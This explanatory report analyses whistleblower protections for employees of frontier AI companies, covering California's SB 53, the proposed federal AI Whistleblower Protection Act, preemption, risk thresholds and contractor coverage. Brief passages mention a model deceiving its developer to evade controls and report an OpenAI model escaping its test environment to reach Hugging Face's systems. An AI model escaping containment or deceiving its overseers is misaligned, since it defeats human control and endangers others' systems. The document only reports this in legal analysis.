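# Whistleblower protections for employees of frontier AI companies

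## What whistleblower protection is and how it reached AI companies

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger through a lawful channel. In the standard case, an employee learns that her employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities, and the employer fires her when it finds out. She then sues or files a complaint with a government agency, seeking compensation or her job back. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide the legal research group LawAI wrote before California passed its AI law, gives the usual justification, which is that fewer people would make such reports if employers could fire them for it, and that the public's interest in having its laws enforced justifies a small interference with freedom of contract.

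American law needs a specific rule against retaliation because employment in every state but Montana is "at will" by default. Either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a statute provides otherwise. Under that default, an employee who is fired for calling a regulator has no legal claim. An anti-retaliation rule prohibits the employer from dismissing her because of the report, though it may still dismiss her for poor work, in a reorganisation, or for no reason. A demotion, a pay cut or the loss of company shares also counts as retaliation if the employer imposes it because of the report.

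Since every other reason for dismissal stays lawful, disputes tend to be about the employer's real reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe one such dispute at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who, weeks earlier, had opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied any link between her objections and her dismissal, and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell from the timing alone which account is right.

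Real cases may also differ from the standard one because the person reporting is a contractor, the danger breaks no law, or the report goes to a manager or a newspaper instead of a public official. A whistleblower law therefore sets conditions on who makes the report, what it contains and who receives it. A report that meets all of these conditions is a protected disclosure, and retaliation for it is unlawful.

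This protection is different from a reward for reporting, a duty to report, or a right to go to the press, though people often confuse them. A reward is payment for useful information, and LawAI notes that only a few federal statutes offer one. The best known is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, pays some informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. An employee who reports a danger and keeps her job receives no payment under whistleblower protection. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists the relief under the main federal AI proposal as reinstatement, back pay and compensation for damages, all of which make up for a loss.

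Whistleblower protection shields employees from retaliation if they report a danger but, unlike a duty to report, does not require them to do so. In AI law, reporting duties fall mainly on companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists that requirement separately from the draft's protections for employees.

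The new AI laws and bills mostly cover reports to officials and to people inside the company, rather than to the press. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, an employee may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over her at the company, or colleagues authorised to investigate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Journalists are not on that list. LawAI warns that a law protecting every leak about a frontier model would let a company obtain a rival's trained model by hiring one employee with access to it, and could help hostile governments copy dangerous capabilities.

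### The American patchwork

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. For everyone else, Congress has legislated by industry and subject. LawAI cites the Federal Railroad Safety Act, which protects railroad workers who report safety violations or gross misuse of federal railroad money. The Food Safety Modernization Act similarly protects people who pack, process, make or transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it protects only complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which polices workplace hazards. Some statutes protect only reports of federal law violations, while others also cover reports of dangerous conditions that break no rule. Most let the worker choose between filing a complaint with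 OSHA and suing in federal court.

In finance, whistleblower protections came after disasters. Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of the energy company Enron and Dodd-Frank to the 2008 financial crisis, and they argue that Congress should not wait for an equivalent in AI. For now, an AI employee has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. These laws cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, so a researcher who reports that her company is deceiving its investors may be protected, but one who reports that a model gives real help with building a weapon usually will not be.

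State law provides some protection. Most of the companies that build frontier models are based in California, so LawAI ranked section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important protection their employees had before SB 53. It covers public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company, and it bars employers from adopting policies against such reports. Like the laws of most states, it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but LawAI describes an Illinois statute that also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

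Where no statute applies, courts have created exceptions to at-will employment. These vary by state, but they typically at least bar an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy", and firing someone for reporting a threat to public safety often counts. This is weak reassurance for an employee deciding whether to speak, because she won't learn the court's view until afterward. LawAI points out that even with a lawyer's help, it is often hard to predict how a court will treat a particular set of facts.

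### The OpenAI agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The issue came to public attention in 2024 because OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements with broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The terms had no end date, and as LawAI reads them, they would have barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, even if they relied only on public facts.

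Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Press coverage of the agreements led OpenAI to apologise and promise to drop the provisions from future contracts. The law had offered Kokotajlo little help, and the episode did not change it. Employers could still generally ask for such terms, although a court might decline to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower.

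In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues summarise it, the signers complained that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they could not speak about their worries, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Lawyers for the OpenAI employees separately wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's agreements broke the SEC's rule against contracts that fail to exempt reports of securities violations. That rule was a poor fit for the employees' concerns because it protects reports about securities, and a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive,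 Sam Altman, that year about what his office calls the alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements.

The letter's two complaints call for different remedies. A ban on dismissing people for their reports would have done little for Kokotajlo, who was already leaving and whose equity was at risk because he would not sign a promise not to criticise the company, before any question of a report arose. His case calls for a rule about contracts. Even that might not have been enough, because he wanted to be free to warn the public, and a rule that voids contracts only where they block reports to officials would leave such a promise in force. A legislature can address the complaint about legality more directly, by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. SB 53 and the main federal bill both do this, with very different thresholds.

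### From the letter to legislation

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key ways to make the industry more transparent. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53, which LawAI took as a sign that whistleblower rules are less divisive than AI regulation in general.

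Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect at the beginning of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and classifies those with over $500 million in annual revenue as "large". According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's main step is to extend existing state protection for reporting violations of law to reports of catastrophic risks, roughly dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

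In Congress, Grassley and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records it as S. 1792, introduced on May 15, 2025. The sponsors based their case on restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which the Office of Senator Chris Coons says have a "chilling effect" on people who might otherwise go to the federal government. The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour matters and seems to have stayed there. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) page on wtfvote.us, a bill-tracking site, listed no later action as of mid-June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a House companion, H.R. 3460. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) listed no action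 after its introduction as of May 2026.

With the bill stuck in committee, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues judged in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

Whether the amendment survived is unconfirmed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8, 2026, with an announcement that does not mention AI whistleblowers. The announcement says the text was drawn from the version the committee reported on June 16 and the version the House passed on July 22. It does not mention a version passed by the full Senate, where senators would ordinarily have voted on a numbered amendment like this one. This is only a weak reason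 to doubt that the amendment survived, because negotiators can add provisions on their own. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions. None has a title about AI or employment, but the last, "Other Matters", could contain the amendment.

### Would a federal law displace California's?

The Great American AI Act could remove whistleblower protections as well as add them. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It includes whistleblower protections, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces to earlier bipartisan bills. It would also preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for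 three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them.

No source settles whether that freeze would cover the whistleblower sections of SB 53. The best evidence that it would is a document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It says that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and it lists whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. Roll Call notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between "federalizing" a law and preempting it. DLA Piper concludes only that the wording "could" preempt the three state laws.

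A court could reasonably find that SB 53's whistleblower sections are not "specifically regulating the development" of a model, even if the rest of SB 53 is. The sections belong to the California Labor Code, and a rule about whom a company may dismiss regulates employment. But they protect reports about the risks of frontier models in particular, so a court could also find that the wording covers them. Section 1102.5 looks much safer under the same wording because it applies to every industry. If the freeze did reach SB 53, employees would depend on whatever the federal act put in its place.

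Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects more broadly that the distinction between development and deployment fails under close examination and puts many state laws at risk, including laws that protect workers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concludes that, as written, its preemption makes it harmful on balance.

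The draft has since led to a narrower, stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. The reported standards do not include whistleblower protection, and it is unconfirmed whether the bill contains any. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only the bill's referral to two House committees.

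| Text | What it is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law on frontier developers, with whistleblower sections in the Labor Code | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792; House companion H.R. 3460) | Federal bill solely about AI whistleblowers | Not law; no reported action since its introduction in May 2025 |
| Amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill | Nearly identical protections, offered in June 2026 | Negotiated defence bill released December 8; whether it includes the amendment is unconfirmed |
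| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft with whistleblower protections and a three-year freeze on some state AI laws | Not law; a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee in July 2026 |

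## Which warnings are protected

A worker may warn about a breach of the law or about a danger that no law forbids. The distinction matters for AI because few laws limit a model's capabilities, so a company can often legally release a model that its own testers consider unsafe. Laws that protect warnings about dangers differ on how serious the danger must be.

### Warnings about a broken law

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects only reports of legal violations, with a small exception for workplace hazards. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation, however minor. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university, also lists unsafe working conditions, but only "with reference to employee safety or health". This exception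 covers a technician who reports faulty wiring in a data centre, but not a researcher who warns of a danger to the public.

SB 53 left section 1102.5 in place and gave employees more breaches to report. The act requires frontier developers to publish and report certain facts about the risks of their models, and a company that fails to do so breaks California law. As LawAI explains in its analysis of the enacted law, section 1102.5 then protects any employee who reports the failure, even one whose job has nothing to do with safety. The reportable breaches include:

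- a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it;
- a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, or a false statement about whether it does;
- a missing transparency report for a new model, or a major change to the framework without a published justification;
- silence about a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

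LawAI considers the ban on misleading statements the first rule that lets employees correct a company's account of its own safety framework, though they can do so only to officials. The ban exempts statements the company made honestly and on reasonable grounds, so an employee who merely disagrees with an optimistic risk assessment may have no breach to report.

The duty to report incidents mostly begins only after harm has occurred. The enacted text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke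 this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect a warning that an incident might happen, even one made inside the company, unless the warning meets the separate test for catastrophic risks.

When it sets developers' duties, SB 53 treats the theft of model weights as an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The whistleblower sections have a wider definition that includes loss of property, but they use it only to decide which employees the law covers. A company that doesn't disclose a theft of its weights therefore breaks no incident-reporting duty under SB 53 if nobody is hurt. An employee who wants to report this would have to find some other broken rule, such as a promise in the company's framework.

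An employee also needs grounds for thinking that the company has not filed its report. LawAI sees a benefit in this requirement because it gives the company a reason to tell its staff what it has already reported, so that they do not send needless complaints to the attorney general.

Ganz and Koch object in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the act leaves the most important warnings to individuals. Developers must publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but before harm occurs they need not report the specifics of any risk, update an assessment when a new risk appears, or do anything about it. This is slightly too strong for large developers, who must comply with their own frameworks. If a framework promises not to release a model with certain capabilities, releasing that model is a breach that any employee may report. But the company writes the framework,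 and a breach is hard to establish if the promise is vague.

### Catastrophic risks under SB 53

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers even when no one has broken the law, but only when they come from covered employees, roughly those whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. The warning must concern "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Each part of the definition of catastrophic risk excludes some warnings.

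LawAI infers that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That is right if nobody else would be badly hurt, but deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, and an attack that kills 49 people will usually seriously injure at least two more. The threshold also applies to the size of the possible harm, not the average expected harm. The act sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material risk". If a 1 percent chance qualifies, then a 1 percent chance of 4,900 deaths is bad enough to report, even though it averages 49 deaths.

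The alternative threshold, $1 billion in property damage, probably extends protection less than it seems to. A fall in share value does not count as damage. More importantly, a warning must still concern a danger to public health or safety. A model that could steal $2 billion on its own without hurting anyone seems to fit the definition of a catastrophic risk, but a warning about it may not be protected.

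The harm must also come from "a single incident". LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. If such a model helped dozens of unrelated poisoners make chemical weapons, and each poisoner killed a few people, each incident might fall below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft from June, has a similar definition with the same figures but no single-incident condition.

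Only three kinds of model behaviour count:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, where no human meaningfully oversees the model;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

This list leaves out conventional explosives and crimes that a model commits under human direction. LawAI reads the act as excluding such crimes no matter how large they are, but a lawyer might still argue that some are covered. The condition concerns oversight of the model's conduct rather than who chose its goal, so a criminal who gives an AI agent a target and then leaves it to work alone may not be meaningfully supervising it.

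Finally, the act excludes three sources of risk. One is information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model. Another is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last is lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin objects to this last exclusion, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and damaged the health of others.

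Developers' duties under SB 53 concern only frontier models, but the law's whistleblower sections let covered employees report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), regardless of size.

### Danger without a number

SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" reverses the order of the adjectives in older laws that protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger". Those laws set no minimum number of victims and list no causes. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, protects government employees who reasonably believe their information is evidence of such a danger to public health or safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe.

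The Illinois statute, quoted in LawAI's design guide, applies to all employees in the state and requires only a good-faith belief in such a danger. LawAI notes that in New York, significant harm to even one person is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks for frontier AI in both states. But both states' general whistleblower laws already contained the broader test, so an engineer in Chicago is protected when warning of more dangers than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

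On an ordinary reading, the test still excludes trivial hazards, because the danger must be "substantial", and general unease, because it must be "specific". An employee who thinks the whole race to build better models is reckless would need, for protection, to point to a particular model or practice and the harm it could do.

The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act would protect reports of an "AI violation" and, by reference, the kinds of disclosure that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers. Congress wrote the latter categories for civil servants, so courts would have to work out how they apply to a private company.

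### What the federal bill covers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects two kinds of report, and neither requires a minimum number of deaths. The U.S. Senate's text defines an "AI security vulnerability" as "any failure or lapse in security" that could "potentially allow" someone, including a foreign government, to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". "Emerging" means roughly at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a leading model's weights would be protected for reporting it, even if no one had stolen them. Under SB 53, her report would have to involve a broken promise in the company's framework or a link to a catastrophic risk.

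Under the bill, an "AI violation" can be "any violation of Federal law" related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security". The bill's definition of AI covers more than frontier models, but it excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

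Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but criticise both meanings. They point out that most new AI rules come from the states, so the bill's reference to federal law leaves out breaches of SB 53 and of AI laws in New York and Colorado. They call it perverse that the bill would protect less than some state laws do. The gap does limited harm to employees in California, who can rely on section 1102.5 when they report breaches of SB 53. It would also shrink if Congress enacted national reporting duties, because breaking those would violate federal law.

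Gitau and colleagues' objection to the words "failure to appropriately respond" is more serious. No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, the bill does not define it, and they expect courts to need years to settle its meaning. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. The company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

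The bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so she would need good grounds, not proof, for thinking the response inadequate. But if she tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, nobody has had a chance to respond, so she has no failure to report. Read strictly, the definition excludes the first internal warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm. Gitau and colleagues would remove the requirement of an inadequate response and protect reports of the danger itself.

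They also note that the bill protects employees who testify or help with official investigations, but not those who help a colleague make a report or refuse an order they believe to be unlawful. An engineer would be protected for reporting a dangerous release, but perhaps not for refusing to carry it out.

### What the employee has to believe

All of these laws can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong. SB 53 and section 1102.5 require "reasonable cause to believe", a standard LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. The employee must hold the belief, and the facts she knows must be enough to lead a reasonable person to the same belief. A good-faith standard is easier to meet because it requires only honesty. An employee who misreads a chart that any competent colleague would have read correctly may act in good faith without having reasonable cause.

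Luskin argues that a whistleblower under SB 53 would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. The enacted text requires only that the whistleblower have reasonable cause to believe it is. But that belief must cover every part of the definition. She needs grounds for thinking that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, in a single incident, through one of the listed kinds of behaviour. Strong evidence that a model is dangerous may not give her grounds for believing any of these things.

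SB 53 also uses a good-faith standard, but for access to the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Protection from retaliation still depends on reasonable cause. LawAI warns that a company could therefore identify and punish an employee who properly used the channel on an honest hunch, and she would have no claim under the new sections. LawAI thinks companies could often identify the employee, particularly if only a small group may use the channel, and nothing in SB 53 explicitly forbids them to try.

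The federal bill protects information that an employee "reasonably believes" concerns a violation or vulnerability, although Luskin describes it as requiring only good faith. It also protects information about an actual violation or vulnerability, so a report that turns out to be accurate seems to qualify whatever the employee's grounds were. SB 53 does not include this second protection.

### The same cases under each law

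The table applies the laws to five warnings. It assumes that the employee works for a frontier developer and reports to an official whom the relevant law recognises. The entries are interpretations of the statutory wording, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Warning | Breach of law (section 1102.5, including SB 53's duties) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53, covered employees only) | Federal bill (not law) | Substantial and specific danger (Illinois and New York; federal act for government staff) |
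|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway | Only if the company also misled people about the risk, broke its framework or broke another law | Yes, if the help is expert-level and not available elsewhere, and the toll could exceed 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Tests show the same for conventional explosives | Not under SB 53's duties, probably even if the company lied about the tests | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes |
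| A model creates a danger with an expected toll of 49 deaths | Only if the company also broke a law | Only if serious injuries or a real chance of a worse outcome take the toll above 50, and the cause is on the list | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes |
| A model could carry out a large cyberattack under human direction | Only if the company also broke a law | No, on LawAI's reading | Yes, if the attack threatens safety, health or national security and the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, if the attack threatens health or safety |
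| One ambiguous test suggests that a model might escape control | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, though good faith is enough in Illinois |

SB 53 best handles the case where a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but even there the protection depends on who makes the report. A covered employee can report the danger directly. A colleague in another department has to show that the company broke a rule, for instance by telling the public that the model gave no such help.

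The explosives case comes from LawAI's design guide, where the company also makes false public statements about its tests. The guide discusses an earlier draft of SB 53, but the enacted text probably gives the same result. Its ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, and conventional explosives are not on the list of catastrophic risks. If the lie broke some other law, such as one against deceiving investors, section 1102.5 would still apply. The threshold and the list thus limit protection for many reports of breaches as well as reports of dangers.

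The broader tests are also limited in the cyberattack case, because they concern health and safety, plus national security in the federal bill. A warning about an attack on hospitals would pass easily, but one about an attack that only drained bank accounts might fail all of these tests, however large the sum.

No law deals well with the ambiguous test. SB 53 lists escape from control among its behaviours, but a single unclear result gives an employee little reason to believe that more than 50 people could be harmed. Removing the 50-person threshold would help only a little, because the employee must still identify a specific danger. Under the federal bill, a company that ordered more tests could reasonably argue that it had responded appropriately. The employee's safest course is probably to gather more evidence first. If she is a covered employee at a large developer, she may also report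 in good faith through the internal channel, though she would run the risk that LawAI describes.

### Should the threshold be high?

Supporters of a high threshold can argue that it produces better reports. An employee who has to explain how a model could injure more than 50 people must think through the mechanism, which is more useful to an official than a general complaint. A high threshold also limits how much confidential information leaves the company and spares officials from sorting through minor grievances. It may also help a bill pass. LawAI thought the drafters of the earlier version of SB 53 aimed to minimise controversy rather than give the strongest protection. In its findings, the California legislature calls for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks.

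Critics reply that employees cannot work out whether they meet the threshold, because AI risks are new and uncertain. LawAI calls the catastrophic-risk test "a high and difficult-to-calculate bar". A tester may know that a model gives dangerous advice without knowing how many people will misuse it or how many would die. If she cannot tell whether the law protects her, she may stay silent even when it does. Luskin adds that companies look for such phrases and argue in court for narrow readings, so she expects valid claims to fail. She notes that the Dodd-Frank Act protects financial whistleblowers without any monetary threshold.

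Recent incidents add to the critics' case. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask whether an employee who had foreseen this could have safely warned the government. SB 53 would probably not have protected her unless she had grounds to expect a far worse result. The model evaded control, but such an intrusion would not normally injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A threshold that excludes warnings about these incidents works against that purpose.

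The critics have the stronger argument, because a law can secure the benefits of a high threshold by other means. Requiring the danger to be "specific" already makes an employee explain what could go wrong. LawAI suggests protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger and, if trade secrets are a concern, limiting that protection to reports made to a designated government office that can handle them securely. This would limit who learns the secrets without requiring the employee to estimate a death toll. Whether a high threshold is needed to screen out minor grievances is harder to judge without figures on how many reports each test produces. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual information on covered employees' reports, but it will not count people whom the threshold deterred from reporting.

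## Who may report, and to which office

Even when a warning's content qualifies for protection, the person making it must also be covered and must send it to an approved recipient. SB 53 protects a limited group for reporting danger and gives them a short list of recipients. The federal bill covers more people and more recipients but, like SB 53, leaves out some of the people who test models for a living.

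### Two groups of employees in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows any employee to report a breach of the act, but only a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. The act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of which employees are covered. The broad reading relies on the whistleblower sections' definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in loss of property. Everyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk, so the law could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks.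 LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide.

A court could find support for either reading. The act directs judges to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the employee. But "responsible" suggests a duty that the company has assigned, and legislators replaced a definition that covered far more people with this phrase. A judge could infer that they meant to exclude most of the staff.

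Suppose a product engineer, while fixing an unrelated fault, finds that a model gives expert help with a pathogen. If the company has broken no rule, her protection depends on whether a judge would consider her responsible for that risk. She could tell a colleague on the safety team and hope that he reports it, but their conversation would not be a protected disclosure. The act requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights. If she received a personal notice, she could cite it as evidence that the company regarded her as covered, though a poster on the office wall would be weaker evidence.

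Protection also depends on the employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The true list was probably longer, since companies seldom publish how much computing power they use in training. Anthropic described itself as a company the bill would govern when it wrote to legislators in support of it. Staff usually know more about training runs than outsiders do, but an employee who works far from them may not know whether the company has passed the computing threshold. LawAI adds that the California Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so a colleague doing the same work under a British contract would have to rely on British law.

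### How contractors dropped out

SB 53's whistleblower sections do not cover the outsiders whom companies often hire to look for dangers in their models. Some of these outsiders are freelance red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, and others work for specialist evaluation firms.

The bill originally covered contractors, and in July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described it as protecting "employees and contractors". The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists the removal of contractors among the amendments that answered opponents' concerns, and notes that red-teamers and auditors lost protection as a result. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that traced the changes in December 2025, found that early drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers. It dates the narrowing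 to amendments between September 2 and 5.

The people who asked for the change have not been publicly identified. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation. He said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. Even after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry when existing law was enough.

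Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is fair, but it only weakly supports excluding contractors. The act protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, so covering contractors would not have protected them if they told a rival or a newspaper. It also would not have given them new access to secrets, since the company had already let them see whatever they were reporting. The real risk is that government offices would receive more reports and might handle them badly. A legislature can address that by regulating how the offices store and share reports.

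Other whistleblower laws already cover contractors, which suggests that including them is workable. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways and found that all the federal laws protect contractors. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected them too. LawAI says New York is among the states whose general whistleblower laws also cover contractors. Low- and mid-level staff keep their right to report breaches of law under SB 53, so the Public Press overstates its case when it describes the law as excluding thousands of them.

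Some contractors may count as employees under the law, whatever their contracts call them. LawAI thinks that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue this in court, and Greenberg Traurig points to California's broad definition of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, under which two companies can share responsibility for a worker. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A freelance red-teamer could argue that testing models is part of an AI company's usual business. But the code has many exemptions, and she would find out whether her argument had succeeded only after she had reported and lost the work.

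LawAI notes that evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation, either for making reports or for taking part in government investigations. A firm's employee can probably rely on section 1102.5 if her own firm dismisses her for reporting a developer's breach of law. But if the developer responds by ending the firm's contract or cutting off its access to models, SB 53 gives the firm no claim, so a firm with one or two large clients has a clear reason not to report.

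LawAI also criticises SB 53's whistleblower sections for leaving out family members, whom the EU's whistleblower directive protects. In the San Francisco area, spouses often both work in AI, so a company could hurt a whistleblower by dismissing her husband. Section 1102.5 already forbids employers from punishing a worker because a relative made a report protected by that section, so the gap mainly affects relatives of people who warn about dangers that don't involve a legal violation.

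### Who is covered by the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a much larger group. The U.S. Senate text defines a "covered individual" to include current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. An "employer" is any person engaged in commerce who pays such an individual for work. The bill sets no computing threshold, so it would reach start-ups, data-labelling companies and evaluation firms.

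The original bill already covered contractors, such as freelance red-teamers, as Luskin correctly reported in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Sayidali and colleagues mistakenly write that amendment 6115, the version offered for the annual defence bill, strengthens the proposal by extending it to contractors.

Coverage of former workers matters because people in this industry often speak out after leaving. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" and names blacklisting as a form of retaliation. SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention former workers.

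The federal definition still leaves a gap for employees of evaluation firms. A red-teamer whom a developer pays directly is covered as its independent contractor. A tester employed by an evaluation firm is covered in relation to that firm, but the developer does not pay her and so does not seem to be her employer. If the developer punished the firm for her report, she would have trouble finding anyone to sue. The bill forbids employers to retaliate "directly or indirectly", but that might help her only if the developer counted as her employer.

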